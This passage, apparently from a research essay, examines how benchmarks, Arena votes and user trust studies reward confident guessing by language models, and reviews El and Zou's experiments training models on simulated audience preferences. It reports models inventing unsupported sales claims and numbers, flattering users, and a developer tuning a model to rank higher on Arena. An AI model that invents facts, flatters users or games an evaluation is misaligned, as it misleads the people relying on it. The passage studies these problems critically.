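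The conflict disappeared when the researchers stated the scoring in each question. With a 1-point penalty for errors, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. The check even helped slightly when the model was told to guess, because the model then used its second attempt to pick the better answer instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, even though they were told the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering, which is a clear sign of overconfidence.

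Users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could learn to follow stated confidence targets in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation. Instructions can greatly change how often a model guesses. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when given no scoring rule, but 1.5% when told that only right answers counted. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra guesses were therefore right about 9% of the time, close to the 10% in the worked example.

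### Developers that accept lower accuracy

Leading developers can argue that they already train models to guess less, even though leaderboards reward guessing. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

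The newer model scored 2 points lower on accuracy but made about a third as many errors. OpenAI released it despite the lower accuracy, so benchmarks don't force a developer to choose the model that guesses more. Some critics, however, expect users to abandon an assistant that often abstains. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

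OpenAI's larger models changed less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that makes the comparison possible. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, and the models answer without searching the web. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to setting a confidence target of 50%.

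The test also measures a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers. In the worked example, the guesser has a hallucination rate of 100% and the abstainer 0%.

In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and would have ranked below both on accuracy alone, but it had the best overall score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Those figures imply a hallucination rate of just under 50%. A program that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth, because only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

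The following spring, according to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 86%, slightly worse than GPT-5's. That rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The site's figure of 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one is too high because it divides 86 by 57.

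Scores rose considerably during 2026. By about September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis's ranking with an overall score of 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In October, Artificial Analysis released a harder set of questions. On this set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first in December, with a score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. The model was therefore wrong on about 12% of the questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5 on the original set a year earlier.

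Most of this improvement probably came from broader knowledge, because Fable 5.2 still often guesses when it lacks the answer. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer on 12%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those missed questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57%. The same calculation gives about 73% for Fable 5.1 on the older questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have rates of 4%, the lowest of the models tested.

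A model can also get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon is much more capable, but it can't have got more than about 66% of the questions right, because a higher accuracy would have put its overall score in the top three. Fable 5.2 therefore beats it on both accuracy and overall score. If each error took off 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score 43, and Argon would beat it with any accuracy above about 49%. The choice of penalty could decide which company's model is ranked most reliable.

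Some newer benchmarks also penalise hallucination. In Artificial Analysis's version of a test of legal work, a document with a material hallucination now earns no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This penalises a model for inventing a source, but doesn't reward it for saying that it couldn't find one.

### Do users vote for models that guess?

Developers also compete in rankings based on users' votes, the best known of which is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings. If voters like confident guesses, models that guess should rise in this ranking even as they lose points on AA-Omniscience.

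In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led Arena's text ranking, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the SimpleQA experiment, it left only about 1% of the questions unanswered, while Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third. These results seem to fit the prediction, but Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate of the four models, so its success with voters could have been unrelated to guessing.

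By spring 2026, the pattern had weakened. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a bank's summary of Arena's results for 8 April, has two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in the top two places, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.4, was sixth. Hallucination rates from that spring, which cover slightly different models, were 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5. If neighbouring versions behaved alike, OpenAI's models guessed the most of the three but ranked below Anthropic's and Google's.

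In late 2026, the models at the top of Arena's ranking guessed very little. The table combines that ranking, published on 22 November and based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026), with the December results from AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Place in Arena | Arena rating | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st | 1,527 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2nd | 1,520 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8th | 1,502 | about 57% |

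(Arena tested Carbon at its high setting, while the hallucination rate is for the medium one.)

The model that users like best is therefore also one of the least likely to guess. Google led the ranking in both years, first with a model that almost always guessed on SimpleQA and then with models that rarely guess on AA-Omniscience, so guessing is evidently not necessary for winning votes.

These comparisons can't show that voters reward abstention, or even that they don't mind it. They cover only a few models, which differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. Gemini 4 Carbon might win votes for its clear explanations and lose some for its caution. Its 25-point lead over Fable 5.2 is also small. On the usual rating scale, it means that Carbon would win about 54% of direct comparisons between the two.

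Many Arena votes have little to do with facts. About 1.5 million are in the creative writing category, where users don't expect a model to admit that it doesn't know something. Fable 5.2 ranks first in that category, and Carbon is lower, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,518 and behind Argon.

AA-Omniscience's instructions also say that abstaining is better than being wrong, whereas Arena's users usually just ask their question. Instructions can greatly change how often a model answers, as GPT-5-mini's switch from abstaining on most questions to answering nearly all of them shows. So the Gemini 4 models may guess more in Arena than their 4% suggests.

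### Length, formatting and tone

Voters respond to style as well as substance. In 2024, the research group that then ran the ranking, LMSYS (2024), developed a correction for four features of an answer: its length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Their method adds the differences in these features to the formula that reward models use to predict preferences:

chance that A wins = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b + w·d))

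Here a and b are the models' ratings, d is the list of style differences, and w is how strongly each difference affects votes. The method estimates the ratings and w together from the votes. If one model wins mostly because it writes longer answers, the method attributes that advantage to length through w, and the model's rating falls.

Length affected votes much more than formatting did. After Arena corrected for both, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Voters had evidently been rewarding some models partly for writing at length. Arena later offered rankings without this correction on separate pages, such as LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025).

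The correction doesn't account for hedging or tone. If voters prefer "The answer is 1932" to "I think it was 1932", the model that sounds surer keeps that advantage in its corrected rating. Researchers could add a count of hedges to the correction, but they would also have to check whether each answer was right, since hedged answers may be less accurate.

Developers can tune models to win votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" in a 2025 interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He said his team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to rank near the top of Arena. He also said Meta tried to follow what users of its own products value instead. Following those users would make public rankings less influential, but it wouldn't remove the pressure towards overconfidence if they also prefer assured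 answers.

Researchers could test this directly by giving voters plain and hedged versions of both right and wrong answers, as Fein and colleagues did with reward models. They would also have to record which voters could tell right answers from wrong ones. A voter who knows when the bridge opened can reward a model for doubting a wrong date, but a voter who doesn't know may notice only that the hedged answer sounds less helpful.

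## How users react to an assistant that admits doubt

Wei Xing, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, expects users to dislike the admissions of doubt that Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to reward. He argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that a chatbot would soon lose its users if it said "I don't know" to 30% of questions.

The argument combines three predictions: a chatbot that stopped guessing would abstain often, its users would leave, and rivals would win them over by continuing to answer everything. Tests of AI models provide plenty of data on abstention. On users, Xing reports that people in a Salt Lake City air-quality project engaged less with readings that the system marked as uncertain. The prediction about rivals is an inference from commercial incentives.

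Users might also like a hedged answer less, or rely on it less, without leaving the product. How much they like answers affects votes and thumbs-up ratings, which developers can use in training. Reliance determines how much harm a wrong answer does, and users who stay bring in revenue. A hedge is supposed to reduce reliance on doubtful answers, so lower reliance on those answers is not a sign that users are about to leave.

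### How often a chatbot would abstain

The 30% figure is not a measured rate, and Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't predict how often a chatbot would abstain in ordinary use. Some released models already abstain more often than that on hard factual questions, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

When models abstain to avoid errors, they also withhold many right answers, because they are poor at telling which of their answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements showing that, given a random right answer and a random wrong one, a model is more confident in the right one about 70% to 85% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the paper's example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, it would keep at most 37 right ones and two wrong ones, and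 say "I don't know" about 60 times. A model that identified its wrong answers perfectly could reach the same error rate by withholding 21. Users of the first model could reasonably complain, since most of the answers it withheld would have been right.

Everyday use is easier than these tests because people ask chatbots to draft emails as well as recall facts, and a chatbot with web access can often search instead of abstaining. If half of a user's messages were factual questions and the assistant abstained on 10% of those questions, the user would see "I don't know" in reply to 5% of messages. An assistant can also give its best answer with a hedge, so the user still gets the right answers that abstention would withhold. Most experiments on users have tested hedges rather than abstention, so they provide only indirect evidence about Xing's prediction.

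### Relying on a hedged answer

Small changes in wording have large effects on whether people say they would rely on an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that 4% of responses favoured relying on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 92% for "I'm quite sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

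*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this work to French, German and Japanese. For each language, 45 people who also spoke English saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", so only the wording could sway participants as they chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer themselves.

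The table shows how often participants relied on strongly confident wording, and how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording on a multiple-choice test. Rathi and colleagues multiply these two rates to estimate the chance that a reader relies on a wrong answer.

| Language | Relied on confident wording | GPT-4o wrong when confident | Relied on a wrong answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
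| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The estimate is rough, because the two rates come from different questions and a reader who saw the full answer might notice a mistake. GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, in line with how Japanese speakers write, but Japanese speakers were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. A developer who based the amount of hedging on English readers' reactions would give Japanese readers too little warning.

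Participants relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested ranked them in the same order. An assistant can therefore gain people's reliance just by leaving out hedges, without sounding emphatic. The researchers had to prompt the models to include hedges.

### What hedges do for accuracy

Relying on an assistant helps a person only when its answer is right. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured both reliance and accuracy in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer unaided. Participants could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The system answered four of the eight questions correctly. For two of the groups, a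 random half of its answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 33% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 48% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 40% | 3.36 |
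| No AI | 58% | 74% | 65% | – |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by 9 points. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, and accuracy on the others did not fall. Participants searched the internet for 34% of the questions with a first-person hedge, compared with 23% when the same system didn't hedge. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy that weren't statistically significant.

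The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, which made them as common on right answers as on wrong ones. An assistant that hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong should help users more. However, when the AI was wrong, even the group with first-person hedges did much worse than the group without AI, so the hedges removed only part of the harm.

An AI's certainty also affects how sure people are of their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were roughly a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Whether the AI was right had less effect on their confidence.

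*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who could ask an AI were much less likely to decline to answer a question, although they were still free to do so. The effect also appeared in a study of 310 people in which every AI answer was wrong. This comparison is between having advice and having none, so it does not show whether an assistant that sometimes said "I don't know" would preserve more of its users' caution.

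### Judging an answer from its wording

People find it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers contain no hedge. The 301 participants in the UC Irvine experiments mentioned in the opening section read a question and a language model's explained answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities. When one right and one wrong answer were compared, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, so much of the models' information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them.

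The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length. Participants' confidence rose at each level of stated certainty. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them spot errors. Long explanations can therefore give users unearned confidence even without confident wording. A developer who added hedges but kept long explanations would fix only part of the problem, and Arena's voters have rewarded length in the past.

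Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of responses to the models' internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for the lowest probabilities and "I am sure" for the highest. This brought participants' estimates of accuracy closer to the models' actual accuracy and made the estimates better at separating right answers from wrong ones. They calculated this by selecting responses in which the wording happened to match, so nobody used an assistant that followed the rule throughout. Still, the result suggests that developers could convey a useful amount of doubt with information they already have.

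An assistant's doubt helps users only if they can act on it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. These participants knew little about the subjects, whereas those in the medical experiment could search the internet, so a hedge is probably most useful to someone who has another source.

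### After users see a confident error

Even if users rely more on an overconfident assistant at first, they may rely on it less after seeing its errors. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this. Participants played 60 rounds of a betting game with a simulated AI. In each round, they saw a question, the AI's answer and its stated confidence, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the outcome. The researchers invented the questions so that nobody could know the answers.

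For most of the game, the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. But starting in round 11, one group saw the AI make five errors in a row at 70% to 100% confidence. They bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw no such errors, and their bets stayed lower even though the AI's confidence was informative again for the remaining 45 rounds. Their winnings also grew more slowly, by 4.0 cents a round instead of 5.2.

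Another group saw the assistant give five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less, but their winnings grew by only 4.2 cents a round, almost as slowly as those of the group that saw confident errors. Users may forgive an assistant for hedging too much, even though it reduces their winnings.

One confident error lowered bets by half a cent, which was not a significant change. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. A user might therefore become somewhat warier of an assistant's legal answers after a program it wrote fails. Outside the laboratory, the two uses may be weeks apart, which could weaken the effect.

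The bets measure how much people thought they could learn from the AI's confidence, not only how much they trusted its answers, because a participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents against it. Participants had to keep playing with the same AI, so the experiment can't show whether they would have replaced it.

### Using an assistant repeatedly without learning the answers

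Chatbot users aren't told after every answer whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that feedback. Students first answered 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an assistant built on GPT-4.5 and instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. The instructions warned students that the assistant might not always be correct.

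Some students learned the right answer after each conversation, and others did not. The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Learned the right answers | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
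| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

(The third experiment's rows leave out a comparison group that received one-line hints instead of conversations.)

The first two experiments used a final question on which students had felt unsure, which made them easy to persuade. The third used one that they had answered correctly, with average confidence of 95%, so the assistant always had to talk them into an error. In both settings, students who learned the right answers came to distrust the bad assistant, though not completely. Those who didn't learn them were about as likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times. (The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant.)

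Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust over time. The third experiment suggests that visible success can help too. An assistant that had always been right persuaded 67% of the students who knew its record, but only 38% of those who didn't. So good assistants would also gain if users learned the correct answers.

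In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, students accepted right answers 84% of the time and wrong answers 57% of the time across the first two experiments. They had felt confident about these questions, so they could probably judge the arguments. The difference disappeared on questions they felt unsure about, which are likely the ones where people most need an assistant.

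The assistants differed in accuracy, but all of them argued hard for their position, so the experiment does not show whether a hedging assistant would have kept more trust after its errors. Repeated use alone did not expose even an assistant that was always wrong, and ordinary overconfidence is much harder to notice, so users are unlikely to penalize an overconfident assistant through experience alone. The result agrees with the experiments on human advisers, in which accuracy did not significantly affect influence when people received no feedback. People may trust AI advisers even more than human ones. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

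### Liking the answer and wanting to come back

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much they wanted to use the system, a question closer to Xing's prediction. First-person hedges lowered the average rating from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale, and one participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not lower the rating, and neither kind of hedge significantly changed beliefs about whether the system was competent and honest.

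The wording that improved users' accuracy most therefore also made them least keen to use the system. A company that tested both kinds of hedge and kept the one users preferred would choose the impersonal form, which had no significant effect on accuracy. Human advisers who said they were "not sure" also put people off, while those who described events as uncertain did not.

This gives Xing some support, but it only reflects what participants said they wanted at the end of a 20-minute session. The system was also wrong half the time and hedged at random, so participants may have disliked its hedges because they didn't help them find errors. Someone who learned over several weeks that an assistant's hedges were usually justified might come to value them.

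Users may also differ in how much doubt they want to hear. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a paper on how assistants remember users' preferences, predicts that people who like firm answers will prefer an assistant that hides its uncertainty, but does not yet test this. If the prediction is right, a developer could offer both styles, and the overconfident one would go to the people least inclined to question it.

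### What flattery shows, and where it differs

The best evidence that a harmful trait can make people want to return to a chatbot comes from research on flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and accounts of questionable behaviour. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of online forum disputes where members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

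Three experiments with 2,405 people compared a flattering AI with one that disapproved of what the user had done. In one, over eight rounds of live chat, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to the flattering version became surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends, but they rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Across the experiments, flattery raised quality ratings by about 9% to 15%. In the live chat and in one of the experiments with imagined disputes, it also raised people's stated likelihood of returning by 13%.

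Nobody measured whether people actually returned. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so the comparison is between approval and disapproval. Part of the 13% may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than an attraction to flattery. The people who wanted to return had just received advice that made them less likely to repair a relationship, so their wish to return was a poor guide to whether the advice had helped them.

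Overconfidence might work the same way as flattery, but there are reasons to expect a difference. Flattery is pleasant in itself, whereas a confident answer about a drug interaction is valuable mainly because it saves the user from checking. That value disappears if the answer turns out to be wrong. Users may never discover that praise was undeserved. When a chatbot takes their side in a quarrel, for example, there is no correct answer to check against, and the chatbot may never receive the other person's account. Users are much more likely to notice when a program fails to run.

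Flattery and overconfidence can conflict. Suppose a user insists that a bridge opened in 1923, and the assistant correctly believes that it opened in 1932. A flattering assistant gives way, expressing less confidence than it should, while an overconfident one would hold its ground even when the user was right. Training an assistant to please people could therefore make it less assertive whenever they disagree with it. The traits reinforce each other when the user holds a false belief and the assistant firmly agrees, because that agreement is both flattering and overconfident.

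### Whether users leave

No public data appear to link an assistant's expressed confidence to whether users keep using it or pay for it. Arena's votes record only which of two answers a person preferred, Kim and colleagues measured people's wish to use a fictional system, and participants in the repeated experiments had no second assistant to switch to. Sales figures can't isolate the effect of confidence, because products also differ in price, features and accuracy. Companies that run chatbots can see when users return or cancel and could relate this to how firmly the assistant words its answers, but they have not published such an analysis.

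Rivals' behavior so far only partly fits Xing's prediction. OpenAI and Google have both released models that often abstain on hard test questions, and Google's model still ranked first on Arena. But the same models may abstain much less in conversation, and the tests do not measure whether either company lost users as a result.

A direct test would give randomly chosen users of a real product the same answers with or without hedges, and count how many in each group were still using it months later. A cheaper test would repeat the experiment by Jones and colleagues with two equally accurate assistants, one confident and one calibrated, and let students switch between them after each question. If students chose the confident assistant when they never learned the right answers, but left it when they did, Xing and his critics would each be right about a different kind of question. In that case,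 admitting doubt would lose an assistant users on questions about leases, but not on questions about code, where mistakes soon show.

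## Language models trained to win simulated customers, voters and readers

Researchers can run a whole cycle of selection in a few hours, instead of following real users for months, by having a language model play the users. They let the simulated users choose between two texts, train the model that wrote them on the winners, and check how its writing has changed. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Training made the models more popular with their simulated audience, but usually also made them claim more than their sources supported.

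### Three contests for an audience

In the sales task, a model read an online product listing and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the elections task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech. In the social media task, it turned a news article into a post meant to attract likes. The instructions for all three tasks required it to stay faithful to the source.

Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the texts. Both are open models with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two competing texts, commented on them, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like.

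El and Zou trained the writer models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes several versions of a text and then trains on the one the audience preferred. Text feedback adds training to predict the audience's comments, so the model also learns something about why a version won.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems. It marked a sales pitch as misrepresentation if it seemed to involve an unfair or deceptive trade practice of the kind US consumer law forbids. It checked speeches and posts for "disinformation" by looking for numbers that did not appear in the source, which is much narrower than the usual meaning of the word. It also checked speeches for charged populist phrases such as "take back", and posts for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. El and Zou labelled 20 examples for each check by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 16 for unsafe encouragement and 18 for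 every other check.

One of the products was a case for a Garmin Fenix 5X watch. Before training, the model pitched the case as protection for the watch and made no claim about the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it advertised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the listing did not mention silicone.

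### Gains and harms in the same model

El and Zou measured success by having the audience choose between a trained model's text and the untrained version's. If training made no difference, each would win half the time. The "excess win rate" is the number of percentage points above 50%, so a score of 6.3 means the trained version won 56.3% of comparisons. In their abstract, they call this a 6.3% increase in sales, which is misleading because every customer had to buy one of the two products.

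In the table, each row gives the gain and the harm for the same model and the same training method.

| Task | Model | Training | Excess win rate | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Rejection | 0.1 | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57.1%) | – |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | – |
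| Sales | Llama | Rejection | 6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% (+5.7%) | – |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) | – |
| Elections | Qwen | Rejection | 2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22.3%) | 26.7% → 30.0% (+12.5%) |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.22% (+26.8%) | 26.7% → 29.9% (+11.9%) |
| Elections | Llama | Rejection | 4.2 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.0% → 24.4% (+6.2%) |
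| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+8.5%) |
| Social media | Qwen | Rejection | 5.4 | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139.2%) | 1.60% → 1.69% (+5.6%) |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Social media | Llama | Rejection | 2.8 | 7.78% → 6.64% (−14.7%) | 0.98% → 1.24% (+26.5%) |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

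The abstract mixes figures from these rows. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain belongs to Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the rise to Llama after text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain of 4.9 points with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. Only the social media figures come from a single model and method. The abstract for the ICML version has the same pairings. Correcting them doesn't always make the harm look smaller, since Llama's 4.9-point gain came with 26.2% more disinformation, compared with the 22.3% in the abstract.

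A bigger problem is that some of the percentages rest on very few flagged texts. The published sales rates match counts out of 1,024 pitches in each of three runs, which would make the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing a rise from 70 flagged pitches to 80, out of 3,072. The untrained model's count varied from 18 in one run to 26 in each of the other two, so ten extra pitches could easily be chance. El and Zou would have needed roughly 36,000 pitches from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of this size. Qwen's 57% rise, from 28 flagged pitches to 44, is of borderline statistical significance.

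Some of the other changes are unlikely to be due to chance. After training with text feedback, the number of Qwen's posts containing unsupported numbers rose from 51 to 147, while Llama's fell from 239 to 170. The same training on the same task made Qwen less faithful to its sources and Llama more faithful.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism rose by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that some harms depend on the audience. But the untrained models' rates also differed between the two sets of runs, even though their instructions did not mention the audience. Llama's rate of disinformation in posts, for example, was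 7.78% in one set and 5.86% in the other. Something else must have varied, perhaps the choice of articles, and it could explain some of the differences between audiences.

In the social media results, disinformation rates converged after text feedback with both audiences. The untrained models' rates ranged from 1.7% to 7.8%, but after text feedback all four rates were between 4.8% and 5.7%. Text feedback trains both models to predict GPT-4o-mini's comments, so both may have moved towards a style that GPT-4o-mini favours, with a certain amount of numerical detail. That would explain why Qwen's rate rose and Llama's fell. El and Zou warn that a simulated audience may favour texts that match its own style.

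### Did the false claims win customers?

El and Zou describe a trade-off in which models become less honest as they gain an audience. The two often changed together in their results, but the flagged claims can't explain most of the gains. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches. If those pitches had won all their comparisons instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the win rate, but the actual gain was 5.9. For Qwen's posts, the same generous assumption explains 2.4 of the 7.5 points gained. The audience must have been responding mainly to something else, such as livelier writing or vague praise that GPT-4o did not flag. Qwen's sales pitches support this interpretation, since their misrepresentation rose while their win rate barely moved.

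Unsupported claims may therefore be a by-product of learning to write vivid, specific pitches. Such pitches state more details, and some of those details won't be in the listing. In deployed systems, a by-product is about as worrying as a winning tactic, because it would spread just as well along with the trait that wins. But it might be easier to remove. If false details contribute little to a pitch's success, a company could filter them out and lose few customers.

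El and Zou also did not train a copy of the model on randomly chosen texts as a control. Their comparison of trained and untrained models therefore can't show that the audience caused the change, because fine-tuning a model on any of its own pitches might make it somewhat less careful about the source.

Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou asked 38 people to choose between pitches from a trained and an untrained model for 49 products. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it won in simulation. The result is a little less certain than El and Zou's statistics imply, because they treat the 925 choices as independent even though each person made about 25 of them. The participants saw only the two pitches, so they had no better chance than the simulated customers of noticing invented claims.

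A company could easily run this kind of training. El and Zou fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service, and the fine-tuned model's sales pitches beat the original's 58.1% of the time. The service rejected the elections task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

### From unsupported claims to overconfidence

The silicone claim is a plausible example of overconfidence, because the model did not know what the case was made of but wrote as if it did. But many watch cases are silicone, so the claim may well have been true. To show that the model was overconfident, one would have to collect many such claims and find that they were right less often than their plain wording implied. El and Zou did not do this. Their checks test whether a claim appears in the source, so a correct guess counts against the model as much as a wrong one.

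The checks also do not measure whether hedges became rarer or whether the models' internal probabilities changed. The disinformation check covers only numbers, so a post that confidently stated a false cause for an accident could pass. It counts posts with at least one unsupported number, so the count can rise simply because posts contain more numbers. In one of El and Zou's examples, an untrained model avoided getting the death toll of a bombing in Quetta wrong by giving no casualty figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the post correctly gave at least 78 deaths, and after text feedback it wrongly gave 80.

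More specific claims still matter because specificity is one way of expressing certainty. A writer that first doesn't mention the material, then says "high-quality materials", then "silicone" is narrowing its claim, much as the competing advisers in Radzevick and Moore's market narrowed their guesses. El and Zou's results are consistent with competition having this effect on language models, but the results for Qwen and Llama on social media were the opposite, so the effect isn't general.

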